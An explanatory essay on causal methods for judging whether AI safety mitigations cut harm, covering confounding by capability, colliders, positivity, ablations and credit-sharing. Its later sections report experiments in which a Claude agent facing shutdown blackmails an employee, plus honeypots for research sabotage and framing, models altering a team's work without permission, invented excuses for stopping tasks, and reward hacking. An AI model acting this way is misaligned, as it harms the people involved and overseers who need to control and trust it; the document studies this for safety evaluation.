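A more capable base model can be a common cause of both safeguards and harm, since developers may add safeguards because a model has become more capable, and capability can affect harm directly. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned about this problem in *Safetywashing*, which examined how far common safety benchmarks simply tracked general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

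They collected each model's scores on a dozen ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, and used each model's value on it as its capability score. For their 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the ability tests. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark.

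Many of the correlations were high. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two measures of which answers people prefer, had correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62, about as high as the average correlation of 0.68 among the ability tests themselves. However, an answer people prefer isn't necessarily harmless, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

Later work has found a less regular pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure among its original 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 across all 40. Within single organisations, the correlation between capability and safety was positive in some and negative in others, and averaged near zero. After adjustment for capability, the organisation that made a model still accounted for about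 a third of the variation in safety rankings on one measure and more than half on another. Better safety work at some companies could explain this, but the companies also differ in their data, system prompts and much else.

Individual tests also disagree about whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers over many steps, finds that more capable models tend to act more safely. Its safety rate covers only runs that ended in a clear verdict and leaves out those in which the agent failed to execute the task. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in everyday life, finds that greater capability brings almost no safety benefit within two families of models. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the harm score, on which higher is safer, by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash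 to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the capability score by 0.61 and the harm score by 0.11.

Greater capability can also make harm worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can help to design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. So a developer cannot assume either that a better base model contributed to a fall in harm or that it didn't. The effect probably depends on the type of harm. As models improve, agents should make fewer mistakes from misreading their instructions, but answering a request for a working weapon design becomes more dangerous.

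If the developer has several earlier models without the mitigation, it can check whether the more capable ones caused more or less harm on the same test. Three or four models will give only a rough idea, but that is better than assuming capability has no effect.

### Comparing models from outside

Outsiders who compare published models have a harder job than the developer, because they often don't know all the ways the models differ and cannot adjust for differences that haven't been disclosed. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* notes that companies routinely keep even the size of their proprietary models secret. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often don't disclose the mix of pretraining data.

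The same work identifies calendar time as a prominent confounder. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, and it is tempting to credit their improved architectures. But over the same years, developers also chose training data that more closely resembled the benchmarks:

new architecture ← calendar time → training data closer to the test → benchmark score

Most of the evidence for this path comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They studied "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test to prepare a model, for example by including multiple-choice questions in its training data. This differs from leaking the test's own questions, and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

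They took 56 base models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention such practices. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions and estimated θ again.

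As a check, the researchers created the suspected problem on purpose. Using only older models, they trained copies on the test task and compared the copies with the originals. Then they gave both groups the same further training.

| Comparison | MMLU, gap in points | GSM8K, gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal training on the task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
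| Older models with task training against the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Both groups after equal further training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' advantage almost disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant. Results on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, make memorised questions an unlikely explanation. Newer models had no clear advantage on either test in its usual format. They had a large advantage when the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple-choice questions, apparently because newer models had become better at that format.

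This is a strong result because the researchers changed the suspected confounder instead of only adjusting for it statistically. It still depends on assumptions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out in an appendix. The additional training must be enough that more would make no difference, and training added at the end must have much the same effect as similar material mixed in from the start. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* adds that the adjustment changes the question from how pretraining affects ability to how well a model adapts to the test.

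The method does not carry over directly to safety training. If the developer trained both releases on the same large set of safety examples, it would remove the difference it wants to measure. Equal training would make more sense for testing a different claim, such as that Release B's new architecture makes it safer.

Outsiders also see only the models and scores that companies choose to publish. This causes selection bias, which differs from confounding because it comes from how results enter the comparison. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* cites Singh and colleagues, who showed that some companies tested many private variants before publishing the best score. Suppose a developer has ten candidates for Release B, each with a true harm rate of 9%, and tests each on a separate set of 200 prompts. The lowest measured rate will be about 6% on average. If the developer ships that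 candidate and publishes that figure, about 3 percentage points of the apparent improvement come from choosing the luckiest result and would disappear in a retest.

Pooling many companies' models gives an analyst a larger sample but can hide differences in how the same change affects each model family. If a type of safety training lowers harm by 6 points in one family and has no effect in another, a pooled estimate of 3 points is wrong for both. Effects can also differ among one company's models. For example, Anthropic's improved browser safeguards lowered attack success by nearly twice as many points for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Claude Opus 4.5.

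Data from published models cannot confirm that confounding is absent. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* calls the assumption untestable from observational data alone, and holds that only experiments or prior knowledge of how the data arose can support it. For studies without random assignment, Bulbulia advises researchers to assume that unmeasured common causes exist and to work out how strong they would have to be to overturn the result.

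## Covariate sufficiency: which variables must be known

A developer could list everything that changed between Release A and Release B and still not know which items to adjust for. Estimating an average effect does not require adjusting for all of them, and adjusting for the wrong variables can make the estimate worse. It also requires much less than Russo's covariate sufficiency, the assumption that the model includes all the variables needed to explain the variation in the outcome, which seems to be even more demanding than adjusting for every change.

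### From Stone's ranking to a sufficient set

According to Russo, Stone (1993) ranked the causal assumptions from covariate sufficiency, the strongest, to ignorable treatment assignment, the weakest. Ignorability is another name for exchangeability. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that epidemiologists often call it unconfoundedness and social scientists call it selection on observables. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, describe another of Stone's assumptions, which he called "no confounding" and which falls between the two. For the safety training, the assumptions run as follows, with a still weaker one at the end:

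| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Covariate sufficiency | The developer has measured every variable needed to explain why some conversations end in harm and others do not |
| Stone's "no confounding" | Some causes of harm may be unmeasured, but among conversations alike on the measured variables, they have nothing to do with which ones got the training |
| Ignorable treatment assignment | Among such conversations, getting the training is unrelated to how much harm there would be with it or without it |
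| Equal averages | Among such conversations, the two groups would have the same average harm rate without the training |

The assumption in the last row is enough to estimate the training's effect on the conversations that got it, because a harm rate is an average. It can hold by luck. Suppose Release B's more capable base model adds 3 percentage points of harm and its new filter removes 3. Without the training, B would then have had the same 12% harm rate as A, so subtracting one release's rate from the other's would give the training's effect. Greenland and colleagues note more generally that two groups can differ profoundly in ways that affect the outcome without any confounding, if the effects balance out. But the developer could not defend the assumption without knowing both 3-point effects.

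In practice, the developer needs a sufficient adjustment set, meaning a set of measured variables such that adjusting for them removes confounding. Greenland and colleagues note that having such a set is a weaker condition than Stone's covariate sufficiency.

Dawid defines a sufficient covariate as a variable, or set of variables, that meets two conditions. First, its distribution must be the same whether somebody imposes the treatment or merely observes who gets it, which normally means that its value exists before the treatment decision. Second, among units with the same covariate value and the same treatment, the outcome must not depend on whether the treatment was imposed or arose naturally. In his example, a doctor chooses treatments according to her patients' general health. If she considers nothing else, comparing patients in equal health removes the confounding. *Decision-theoretic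 foundations for statistical causality* (2020) cautions, in a similar example about sickness, that this argument fails if the choice of treatment also depends on something else that predicts the outcome, such as age.

The doctor's example suggests an easier way to find a sufficient set. Suppose a developer's software gives each conversation a risk score and uses the score, plus a random draw, to decide whether to switch on a filter. The score is then sufficient, even if the developer knows little about why some conversations end in harm. The developer needs to know how the software assigned the filter, which its engineers can look up.

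### An average effect without a full explanation

If the developer assigns the intervention at random, it can estimate the average effect without measuring any other cause of harm. Fuller describes the philosopher John Worrall's worry that randomised trials cannot control for every other cause of the outcome, since some causes may be more common in one group by chance. Greenland and colleagues agree that the groups in a given trial will rarely match exactly. Randomisation makes the mismatch zero on average over all possible assignments, and the confidence interval allows for the chance mismatch in any one trial. Unknown causes of harm therefore make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

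A variable can also remove confounding while explaining very little. In the invented case where harm fell between spring and autumn only because users had fewer high-risk conversations, those conversations made up 20% of the spring total. Their harm rate was 8%, against 0.5% for the rest and 2% overall. The share of the variance in harm that risk level explains is:

[0.2 × (0.08 − 0.02)² + 0.8 × (0.005 − 0.02)²] / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.0009 / 0.0196, or about 4.6%

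Holding the mix of conversations fixed removed the whole false improvement, even though more than 95% of the variation remains unexplained. A statistical model that explained 95% of the variation could still estimate the effect wrongly if it left out a filter introduced at the same time as the training.

The stronger demand is useful when the developer wants to predict what the same training will do in its next release. Suppose a randomised test finds that the training lowers harm by 10 points on openly dangerous requests and by 1 point on disguised ones. If 30% of the requests are open, the average effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 points. If attackers learn to disguise their requests and only 10% are open by the next release, the effect drops to 1.9 points. A developer that knew only the average would predict almost twice the true effect.

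Russo, Mouchart and colleagues (2006), in *Statistical Modelling and Causality in the Social Sciences*, aim for this kind of prediction by modelling relations that stay stable when conditions change. They list covariate sufficiency among the usual assumptions of such models, but still include a random component for whatever the model does not explain. To predict the training's effect on the next release, the developer mainly needs to know the variables that alter the size of that effect. It still has to assume that a new base model will respond to the training in much the same way.

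### Adjusting for what the mitigation changed

Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to a model before and after a new round of safety training, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts answered | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 40 |
| Harmful answers as a share of all prompts | 10% | 4% |
| Harmful answers as a share of answered prompts | 20% | 40% |

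Measured over all prompts, harm fell by more than half. An analyst who looks only at answered prompts would conclude that it doubled.

Yet the training need not have made any answer worse. Suppose the model gives the same answers as before to the 100 prompts it still answers. In that case, the training turned 60 harmful answers and 340 harmless ones into refusals. It removed 85% of the harmless answers but only 60% of the harmful ones, so the harmful share of the remaining answers rose.

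The training works through refusal, so refusal is a mediator:

safety training → more refusals → fewer harmful answers

Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, explains that adjusting for a mediator blocks the part of the effect that passes through it. Looking only at answered prompts is the crudest form of this adjustment, because it discards every case in which the training worked by making the model refuse. The developer can still check whether the answers themselves got worse, because it has both versions' responses to every prompt. On the 100 prompts that both versions answered, 40% of each version's answers are harmful.

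A reversal like this is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes or disappears once an analyst accounts for a third variable. People often attribute the paradox to confounding and adjust for the third variable. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding cannot explain every case. Confounding does not explain this reversal, because both versions received the same prompts.

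Some researchers avoid adjusting for mediators by never adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment. Schomaker considers this rule too strict, since a later variable may be unaffected by the treatment and may help to block a back-door path. The number of students using the product after launch is such a variable if a school contract brought them in and the training did not affect how many came or stayed.

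### Reported incidents and other colliders

A collider is a variable that two others on a path both affect, and adjusting for it can create an association between them where there was none. Whether the model answers a prompt is a collider as well as a mediator, because it depends on both the training and what the prompt asks for.

Public discussion of AI harm relies heavily on reported incidents, and reporting is often a collider:

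mitigation → report ← severity of the harm

Suppose 100 conversations a month end in serious harm and 900 in minor harm. Users report 80% of the serious cases and 10% of the minor ones, which makes 170 reports, 47% of them serious. The developer then adds a safety banner with a "report" button. The banner prevents no harm, but users now report half of the minor cases. That makes 530 reports, 15% of them serious. Judging by reports alone, the developer would conclude that harmful conversations had tripled in number and become much milder on average. Scoring a random sample of all conversations would show that neither the amount of harm nor its severity had changed.

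Some published medical studies have this flaw. Several found that women who smoked more during pregnancy had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication. Schomaker attributes this surprising finding to adjusting for the week of delivery. Placental disease affects both the week of delivery and pre-eclampsia, so the week is a collider, and he adds that it is also partly a mediator.

A collider can even come before the mitigation. Suppose half of a developer's product areas worry its lawyers and, independently, half attract difficult requests, which raise the harm rate from 2% to 10%. The developer audits every area with either problem, then adds an ineffective filter to the areas that worry its lawyers. Comparing all the areas correctly shows no effect, because filtered and unfiltered areas both average 6%. But among audited areas, the filtered ones average 6% and the unfiltered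 ones 10%, because the developer audited an unfiltered area only if it attracted difficult requests. Comparing only audited areas would therefore make the filter appear to reduce the harm rate by 4 percentage points.

Gelman (2009) accepts that adjusting for a variable of this kind could do net damage in practice, but he is wary of making that a principle. He would rather adjust for every pre-treatment predictor he can and then deal with whatever problems remain. His rule is a sensible default for variables such as a conversation's topic or language, which exist before the mitigation acts and plausibly affect harm. It does not support adjusting for refusals or reports. In the audit example, adjusting for difficult requests as well would remove the bias, so the problem arises when a developer records audits but not the reasons for them.

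A developer cannot tell from data alone which variables are colliders. *Confounder Selection* (2022) reviews methods for choosing which variables to adjust for and compares how much knowledge of the causal structure each requires. Bareinboim and Plečko, in *On the Structural Basis of Conditional Ignorability*, argue that as the number of variables grows, most data scientists cannot judge ignorability without a causal graph or something like it. Before fitting any model, a developer with thirty columns of usage data should therefore decide which ones the mitigation could have affected.

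### Positivity

Positivity, the requirement that every relevant kind of conversation can occur both with and without the mitigation, has a short formula. With T for the mitigation and L for the adjustment variables, every combination of values l that occurs must satisfy:

0 < P(T = 1 | L = l) < 1

*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that researchers can learn a treatment's effect only for covariate values at which they can observe that treatment. Randomisation meets this condition because, as *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) points out, the chance of treatment in a randomised trial does not depend on the covariates. However, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that randomisation does not guarantee consistency, so the effect of a vaguely defined mitigation is still vaguely defined when a developer assigns it at random.

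Schomaker distinguishes combinations of treatment and covariates that are impossible, as when a filter always runs on questions about explosives, from those that are too rare in the data. Positivity fails in both cases. If a filter runs on 99.5% of 2,000 conversations about drugs, only ten unfiltered conversations are left for comparison. With a true harm rate of 20% in unfiltered conversations, the standard error of the rate estimated from those ten is about 13 percentage points. For this reason, the Oxford notes *Causal assumptions* describe a stricter version of positivity, which requires the probability of treatment to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

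Every extra variable makes such gaps more likely. Ten yes-or-no variables divide conversations into 1,024 groups. If a developer has 20,000 conversations spread evenly across these groups, each has about 20. If a filter ran on a random 5% of conversations, the average group has about one filtered conversation, and more than a third of the groups have none.

The developer can reduce this problem by grouping conversations by their propensity score, the probability of getting the filter given all ten variables. If the variables are a sufficient set, the score alone is also sufficient. But Greenland and colleagues point out that the method works only if the model that produces the score is right, and that sparse data offer little power to check that model. Where the score equals 1, every conversation had the filter, so the developer still has no unfiltered conversations to compare them with.

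Dropping unnecessary variables also helps, and Greenland and colleagues give a rule, due to Robins, for removing them from a set that is already sufficient. Their example is a study of breast implants and cancer with data on diet, exercise, drinking and smoking. The researchers can drop drinking if it is unrelated to implants among women with the same diet and exercise habits. They can then drop smoking if it is unrelated to cancer when the other variables are held fixed. The researchers can use the data to test both conditions, but not to test whether the original set was sufficient.

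### Ten differences and one contrast

Positivity fails completely when every release after a certain date has the mitigation and no earlier release does, as with Releases A and B. If the developer leaves the date out of its analysis, anything else that changed then can confound the result, but if it includes the date, it has no releases to compare. In a regression, the columns for "has the mitigation" and "after the date" would be identical, so the data would determine only the sum of their effects, and no adjustment could separate them. Greenland and colleagues note that this inseparability is also called aliasing in experimental design.

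Counting the unknowns shows how serious the problem is with only two releases. The safety training and the nine other kinds of change in the inventory (base model, pretraining data, other post-training, system prompt, filters, tools, product rules, user mix and calendar time) make ten differences. If each adds its own amount to the harm rate, the fall from 12% to 5% gives one equation:

b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀ = −7

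One equation cannot determine ten unknowns. The training's effect, b₁, could be −7, 0 or +2, and some set of values for the other nine would still make the equation true. Changes can also strengthen or weaken each other, which adds more unknowns. Ten changes, each present or absent, can occur in 1,024 combinations, of which the developer has observed two.

Testing more prompts measures the −7 more precisely but adds no equation. Breaking the results down into 20 topics gives 20 equations but 200 unknowns, because each of the ten changes may have a different effect on each topic. Eleven releases would give ten contrasts, which would be enough to separate the effects only if the changes came in suitably varied combinations and each had the same effect every time. Developers seldom vary their releases this way, but a factorial experiment can create the needed variation by switching changes on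 and off in planned combinations.

Removing unknowns is easier than adding releases. Testing both models on the same prompts in the same week, with the same system prompt, filters and tools, largely removes six of them. The developer then has one equation with four unknowns: the effects of the safety training and of the three other changes to the weights. A test that only sends prompts to the two models cannot separate these four effects.

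### When the training details are secret

Whether a set of variables is sufficient depends partly on who is asking. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) describes a hypothetical patient, Ann, who takes a treatment only when she feels really ill. Ann already knows how she feels, so she learns nothing new about her health from her decision. An outsider who sees her take the treatment learns that she is probably ill, and has to allow for this when judging how well the treatment worked. Similarly, a developer may add safety training on medical questions because a private test of the model's answers gave worrying results. The developer can adjust for the result of that test, while outsiders can only guess that the answers were worse than usual.

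An outside evaluator can still test the releases as whole packages. If the developer sells access to the models without its consumer product's system prompt and filters, the evaluator can give both models the same settings and measure how much of the fall remains. It can also draw a causal diagram that includes the unknowns. Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* shows that when the available assumptions cannot identify an effect, a diagram can suggest which further observations or experiments would help. The evaluator can then ask the developer a few specific questions instead of demanding its whole training recipe.

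To let outsiders judge a claim that safety training reduced harm, a developer would have to disclose at least:

- what the training covered, and what the developer would have shipped without it
- which releases had the training, and from what date
- whether each of the other nine things on the inventory changed, including an explicit "no" where it did not
- why the developer added the training when it did, and what test results or incidents prompted it
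- the numbers of prompts sent, refused, answered and judged harmful for each release, and any that the developer left out
- whether the harmful cases came from a random sample or from reports, and whether reporting became easier
- whether a version of the new release without the training exists, and its harm rate on the same prompts

Disclosing most of these items would reveal little to competitors. A developer can say that its pretraining data changed without saying what it added. But from that alone, the evaluator learns only that the change could explain part of the fall, not how much. The harm rate of a version without the safety training is more useful than the rest of the list because it shows directly how much of the fall other changes explain. It is more useful still if the evaluator can run that version itself.

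## Experiments that isolate one mitigation

A developer that wants to know the harm rate of Release B without its safety training can build that version and test it. This kind of experiment, which removes or adds one component and holds the rest fixed, is called an ablation. It prevents confounding because the developer decides which copies of the model get the mitigation, so a scandal or a more capable base model cannot influence which copies get it. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, exchangeability, positivity, consistency and no interference usually hold by construction in such experiments. The copies start out alike, both versions exist, the developer knows exactly what it changed, and training one copy does not affect another.

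### From a filter switch to live traffic

The easiest experiment switches a filter on and off for the same model. With an output filter, the developer can run the model once with the filter off and then pass the stored answers through the filter. Suppose 90 of 1,000 stored answers are harmful, and the filter blocks 60 of the harmful answers and 20 harmless ones. The harm rate falls from 9% to 3%. The developer has both Y(0) and Y(1) for every answer, so chance variation in the model's output cannot affect the comparison.

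However, a test on stored answers ends at the block, while a real conversation may continue. If half of the 60 blocked users rephrase their request and get a harmful answer the second time, 6% of conversations end in harm instead of 3%. An agent may also try another method when a filter stops one of its commands. To measure these effects, the developer has to rerun whole sessions with the filter on and off.

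Safety training can't be switched off this way, because it changes the model's weights. The developer has to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and train two branches from it, one with the safety dataset and one without. If the second branch gets less training, any difference between the branches could come from the dataset's content or from the extra training. The developer can separate these effects by training the second branch on a placebo dataset. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) generates one set of training documents from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, and a control set from a handbook about "careful work".

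A placebo dataset should come from the same source as the safety dataset. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on sessions of harmless agent behaviour, written by either Gemini or Claude from identical instructions and tasks. Models trained on Gemini's sessions later leaked information in 15.5% of tests, compared with 11.0% for those trained on Claude's and 4.6% for the baseline. The confidence intervals for the two trained groups do not quite overlap, so the difference between them is probably real but modest. A second judge found a similar gap. A developer that compares a safety dataset written by one model with a placebo written by another could mistake such a difference for an effect of the safety content.

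With only one pair of branches, chance variation between training runs could also explain the difference, so the developer should repeat both branches with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Suppose the developer trains three models with the dataset and three without, and all three models trained with it have lower harm rates than the other three. If the dataset had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six score lowest. With two models of each kind it would happen one time in six, and with four of each, one time in 70. More seeds cannot show whether the dataset would work with a different base model, since every run shares the same one, or whether the effect would persist through later stages of training.

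A developer can measure how a mitigation affects real use by randomly assigning accounts in live traffic to a version of the product with the mitigation or one without it. Tests on fixed prompts cannot measure this. Assigning accounts is better than assigning conversations, because with conversations the same person may see both versions and change their behaviour in response. The analysis should keep every account in its assigned group, even if its owner stops using the product, because the mitigation may be why they left.

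This design needs a lot of data when harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% of conversations, the developer needs about 47,000 independent conversations in each group, and a judge accurate enough to find a few dozen harmful ones among them. The design also leaves some users without a safeguard that the developer expects to work, which is hard to defend when the harm is grave. A staged rollout reduces that problem by giving everyone the filter within a few weeks, in random order. The comparison then covers only those weeks, which may be too short for attackers to adapt, and people who switch accounts can still distort it.

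### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed set of training experiments of this kind. They use a test in which a Claude model acts as an email agent with a goal such as serving American interests. The model learns from its emails that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The test measures how often the model uses the affair to blackmail him.

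Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and that no Claude model has done so since Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a comparison between releases, with all the problems of comparing Release A with Release B. The experiments appear in more detail in a longer post of 8 May by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also called *Teaching Claude Why*. The main figures come from different models and tests:

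| What changed | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive releases | Opus 4, then Haiku 4.5 and later models | Blackmail | up to 96% | 0% |
| Training on good actions in scenarios like the test | Sonnet 4 | Average of three scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with ethical deliberation in the responses | Sonnet 4 | Average of three scenarios | 22% | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | Sonnet 4 | Average of three scenarios | 22% | about 1% |
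| Advice to users with dilemmas, 3 million tokens | Sonnet 4 | Average of three scenarios | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, and stories | A base model with general chat training | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The three scenarios are honeypots, which offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The unethical options are blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

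Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations for the blackmail. Training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap. They now favour the third explanation, because nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. They think the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about treacherous machines, when a situation is unlike those chats. One of their experiments changed only the AI's name in a research-sabotage scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under other names than as Claude, which fits their explanation but does not prove it.

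The researchers first tried to reduce misalignment by training the model on scenarios very similar to the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts and kept only those in which the model resisted temptation, but misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write its responses under an extra instruction, for example to respect human decisions and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and the best version cut misalignment to about 3%.

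The right baseline for measuring the value of that deliberation is 15%, since both datasets showed good actions in scenarios like the test. The gain is therefore about 12 points, from 15% to 3%. Limiting the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the gain. But the extra instruction may have changed the length and tone of the responses as well as their reasoning. The 3% also comes from the best of several instructions, and choosing the best result slightly exaggerates the gain, though hardly by enough to explain a 12-point difference.

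The 3-million-token dataset was much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. Training on it worked as well as training on the 85-million-token set of honeypots, which is the basis for Anthropic's claim of a 28-fold gain in efficiency. Kutasov and colleagues also tried leaving out steps in the process that produced the advice. Without a step that improved the users' questions, misalignment rose from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, it rose to 19%, just below the 22% for Sonnet 4 without any of this training.

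In the experiment with documents, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it general chat training. They trained the comparison model without the documents. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not mention blackmail. Because the comparison model was not trained on placebo documents, the experiment does not show which part of the content mattered. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well as their own, many of which showed characters with good mental health.

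Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether such gains survive reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model gets rewards for good results. Versions of a Haiku-class model that started out better behaved than others remained so. But this training was mainly meant to make the model less harmful, so the result is little evidence of whether the gains would survive months of rewards for finishing coding tasks. They do not claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect models against the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

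These results cannot meaningfully be combined to estimate the effect of both methods on Opus 4, and no experiment applied both to that model. Ethical deliberation cut misalignment from 22% to 3%, and the documents cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Applying both proportional reductions to Opus 4's 96% rate would give about 4%, a drop nearly as large as the one observed. But the 96% is the highest rate for one model, the 22% is an average over three scenarios for another, and the 65% comes from a model that had not had Anthropic's full safety training.

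### How much of the fall between releases they explain

Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the honeypots that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 then had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Other changes between those releases could have contributed to this difference, but the controlled runs on Sonnet 4 were consistent with it. In those runs, training on honeypots lowered the test score without improving results on a broader automated assessment that Anthropic had kept separate, so it mostly made the test less informative. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

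Haiku 4.5 was the first model to score zero. Anthropic applied the newer methods to its released models only from Opus 4.5 onwards, after the headline fall from 96% to zero, so those methods cannot have caused the fall. The honeypot training is a more likely cause of Haiku 4.5's score, though Anthropic has not published results for a version of the model trained without it. The newer methods may explain why later models stayed at zero after Anthropic stopped using the honeypots.

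Kutasov and colleagues do not quantify even that smaller claim. They mention "more prosaic improvements" to the training data, exercises and rewards over the same period, but do not report a version of Opus 4.5 that had those improvements without the new methods. The later models' training data may also have included descriptions of the test. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published it, so such exposure cannot explain the experimental results, but it could still affect later releases. The experiments establish that the new methods can cause large falls in Sonnet 4 and in a base model. This makes the methods a credible cause of good behaviour in later models, but does not show how much of that behaviour they caused.

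Independent researchers cannot easily repeat this work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an outside reproduction of a different Anthropic result, reports that its researchers had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. Kutasov and colleagues say that replication by other laboratories is still needed.

Evidence is mixed on whether models with a perfect blackmail score behave well elsewhere. In a research-team scenario designed by Lynch and colleagues, Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the team's work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5, though they told the team each time. The scenario came from a search for failures, so these are not general rates. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who works mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 describes AIs inventing nonsensical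 excuses for stopping before a task is done, though he says his way of using them makes such problems more common or more visible. Neither account contradicts the experiments on Sonnet 4, but both are evidence against assuming that a model with a perfect blackmail score is free of other misbehavior.

### Dividing credit between two measures

Kutasov and colleagues also changed two things at once. They added descriptions of tools the model did not need to simple chat exercises and made the system prompts more varied, while leaving the user's request unchanged. Misalignment then fell faster during training. The comparison shows that the two changes helped together, but not how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires four versions of the exercises: neither change, each change alone, and both.

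Suppose a developer runs such a two-by-two experiment with safety training and an output filter, and gets these invented harm rates:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 20% | 5% |
| Safety training | 8% | 4% |

Together, the two measures lower harm by 16 percentage points. If the developer counts the training first, the training gets credit for 12 points (20 to 8) and the filter for 4 (8 to 4). If it counts the filter first, the filter gets credit for 15 points (20 to 5) and the training for 1 (5 to 4). All four numbers are correct, and the credits add up to 16 in either order.

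One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over both:

training: (12 + 1) / 2 = 6.5 points

filter: (15 + 4) / 2 = 9.5 points

Economists call this average the Shapley value. The order matters because the measures overlap. Alone, they lower harm by 12 and 15 points, a total of 27, but together they lower it by only 16. If neither measure ever causes harm itself, the 11-point difference consists of cases that either one would have stopped alone. The Shapley value credits each measure with half of those cases.

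The training alone leaves 40% of the original harm, and the filter alone leaves 25%. If they worked independently, both together would leave 10%, a harm rate of 2%, but the actual rate is 4%. The training and the filter therefore stop the same requests more often than chance would produce, so the developer would probably gain more from a measure aimed at the requests that get past both.

The averages are a fair convention for sharing credit, but neither is the effect of a decision the developer could make. The relevant figure is 1 point if the developer is considering dropping only the training, and 4 points if it is considering dropping only the filter. The 19-fold reduction that Kutasov and colleagues credit to rewriting the responses was likewise measured with all the other steps in place, and it might have been much smaller without them.

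Because the filter can be turned on or off without retraining, the four versions require only two trained models. The number of prompts is a bigger obstacle. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 4% rate, again with an 80% chance of success, takes about 6,700 independent prompts per version, or fewer if all versions get the same prompts. Each further measure doubles the number of combinations, so with three measures the developer has to test eight versions and average over the six orders in which the measures could be added.

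### From a small model to the released one

Training the largest models twice is often too expensive, so developers experiment on proxy models, which follow the same recipe with far less computing power. The experiment on the small model can be flawless and still give the wrong answer for the large one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* states the assumption needed to carry the result over:

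τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

Here τ is the effect of a treatment a on an outcome y, ψ is the training recipe of the model that matters, and ψ′ is the recipe of the proxy. For safety training, the equation means that the dataset lowers harm by the same amount in the small model as in the released one.

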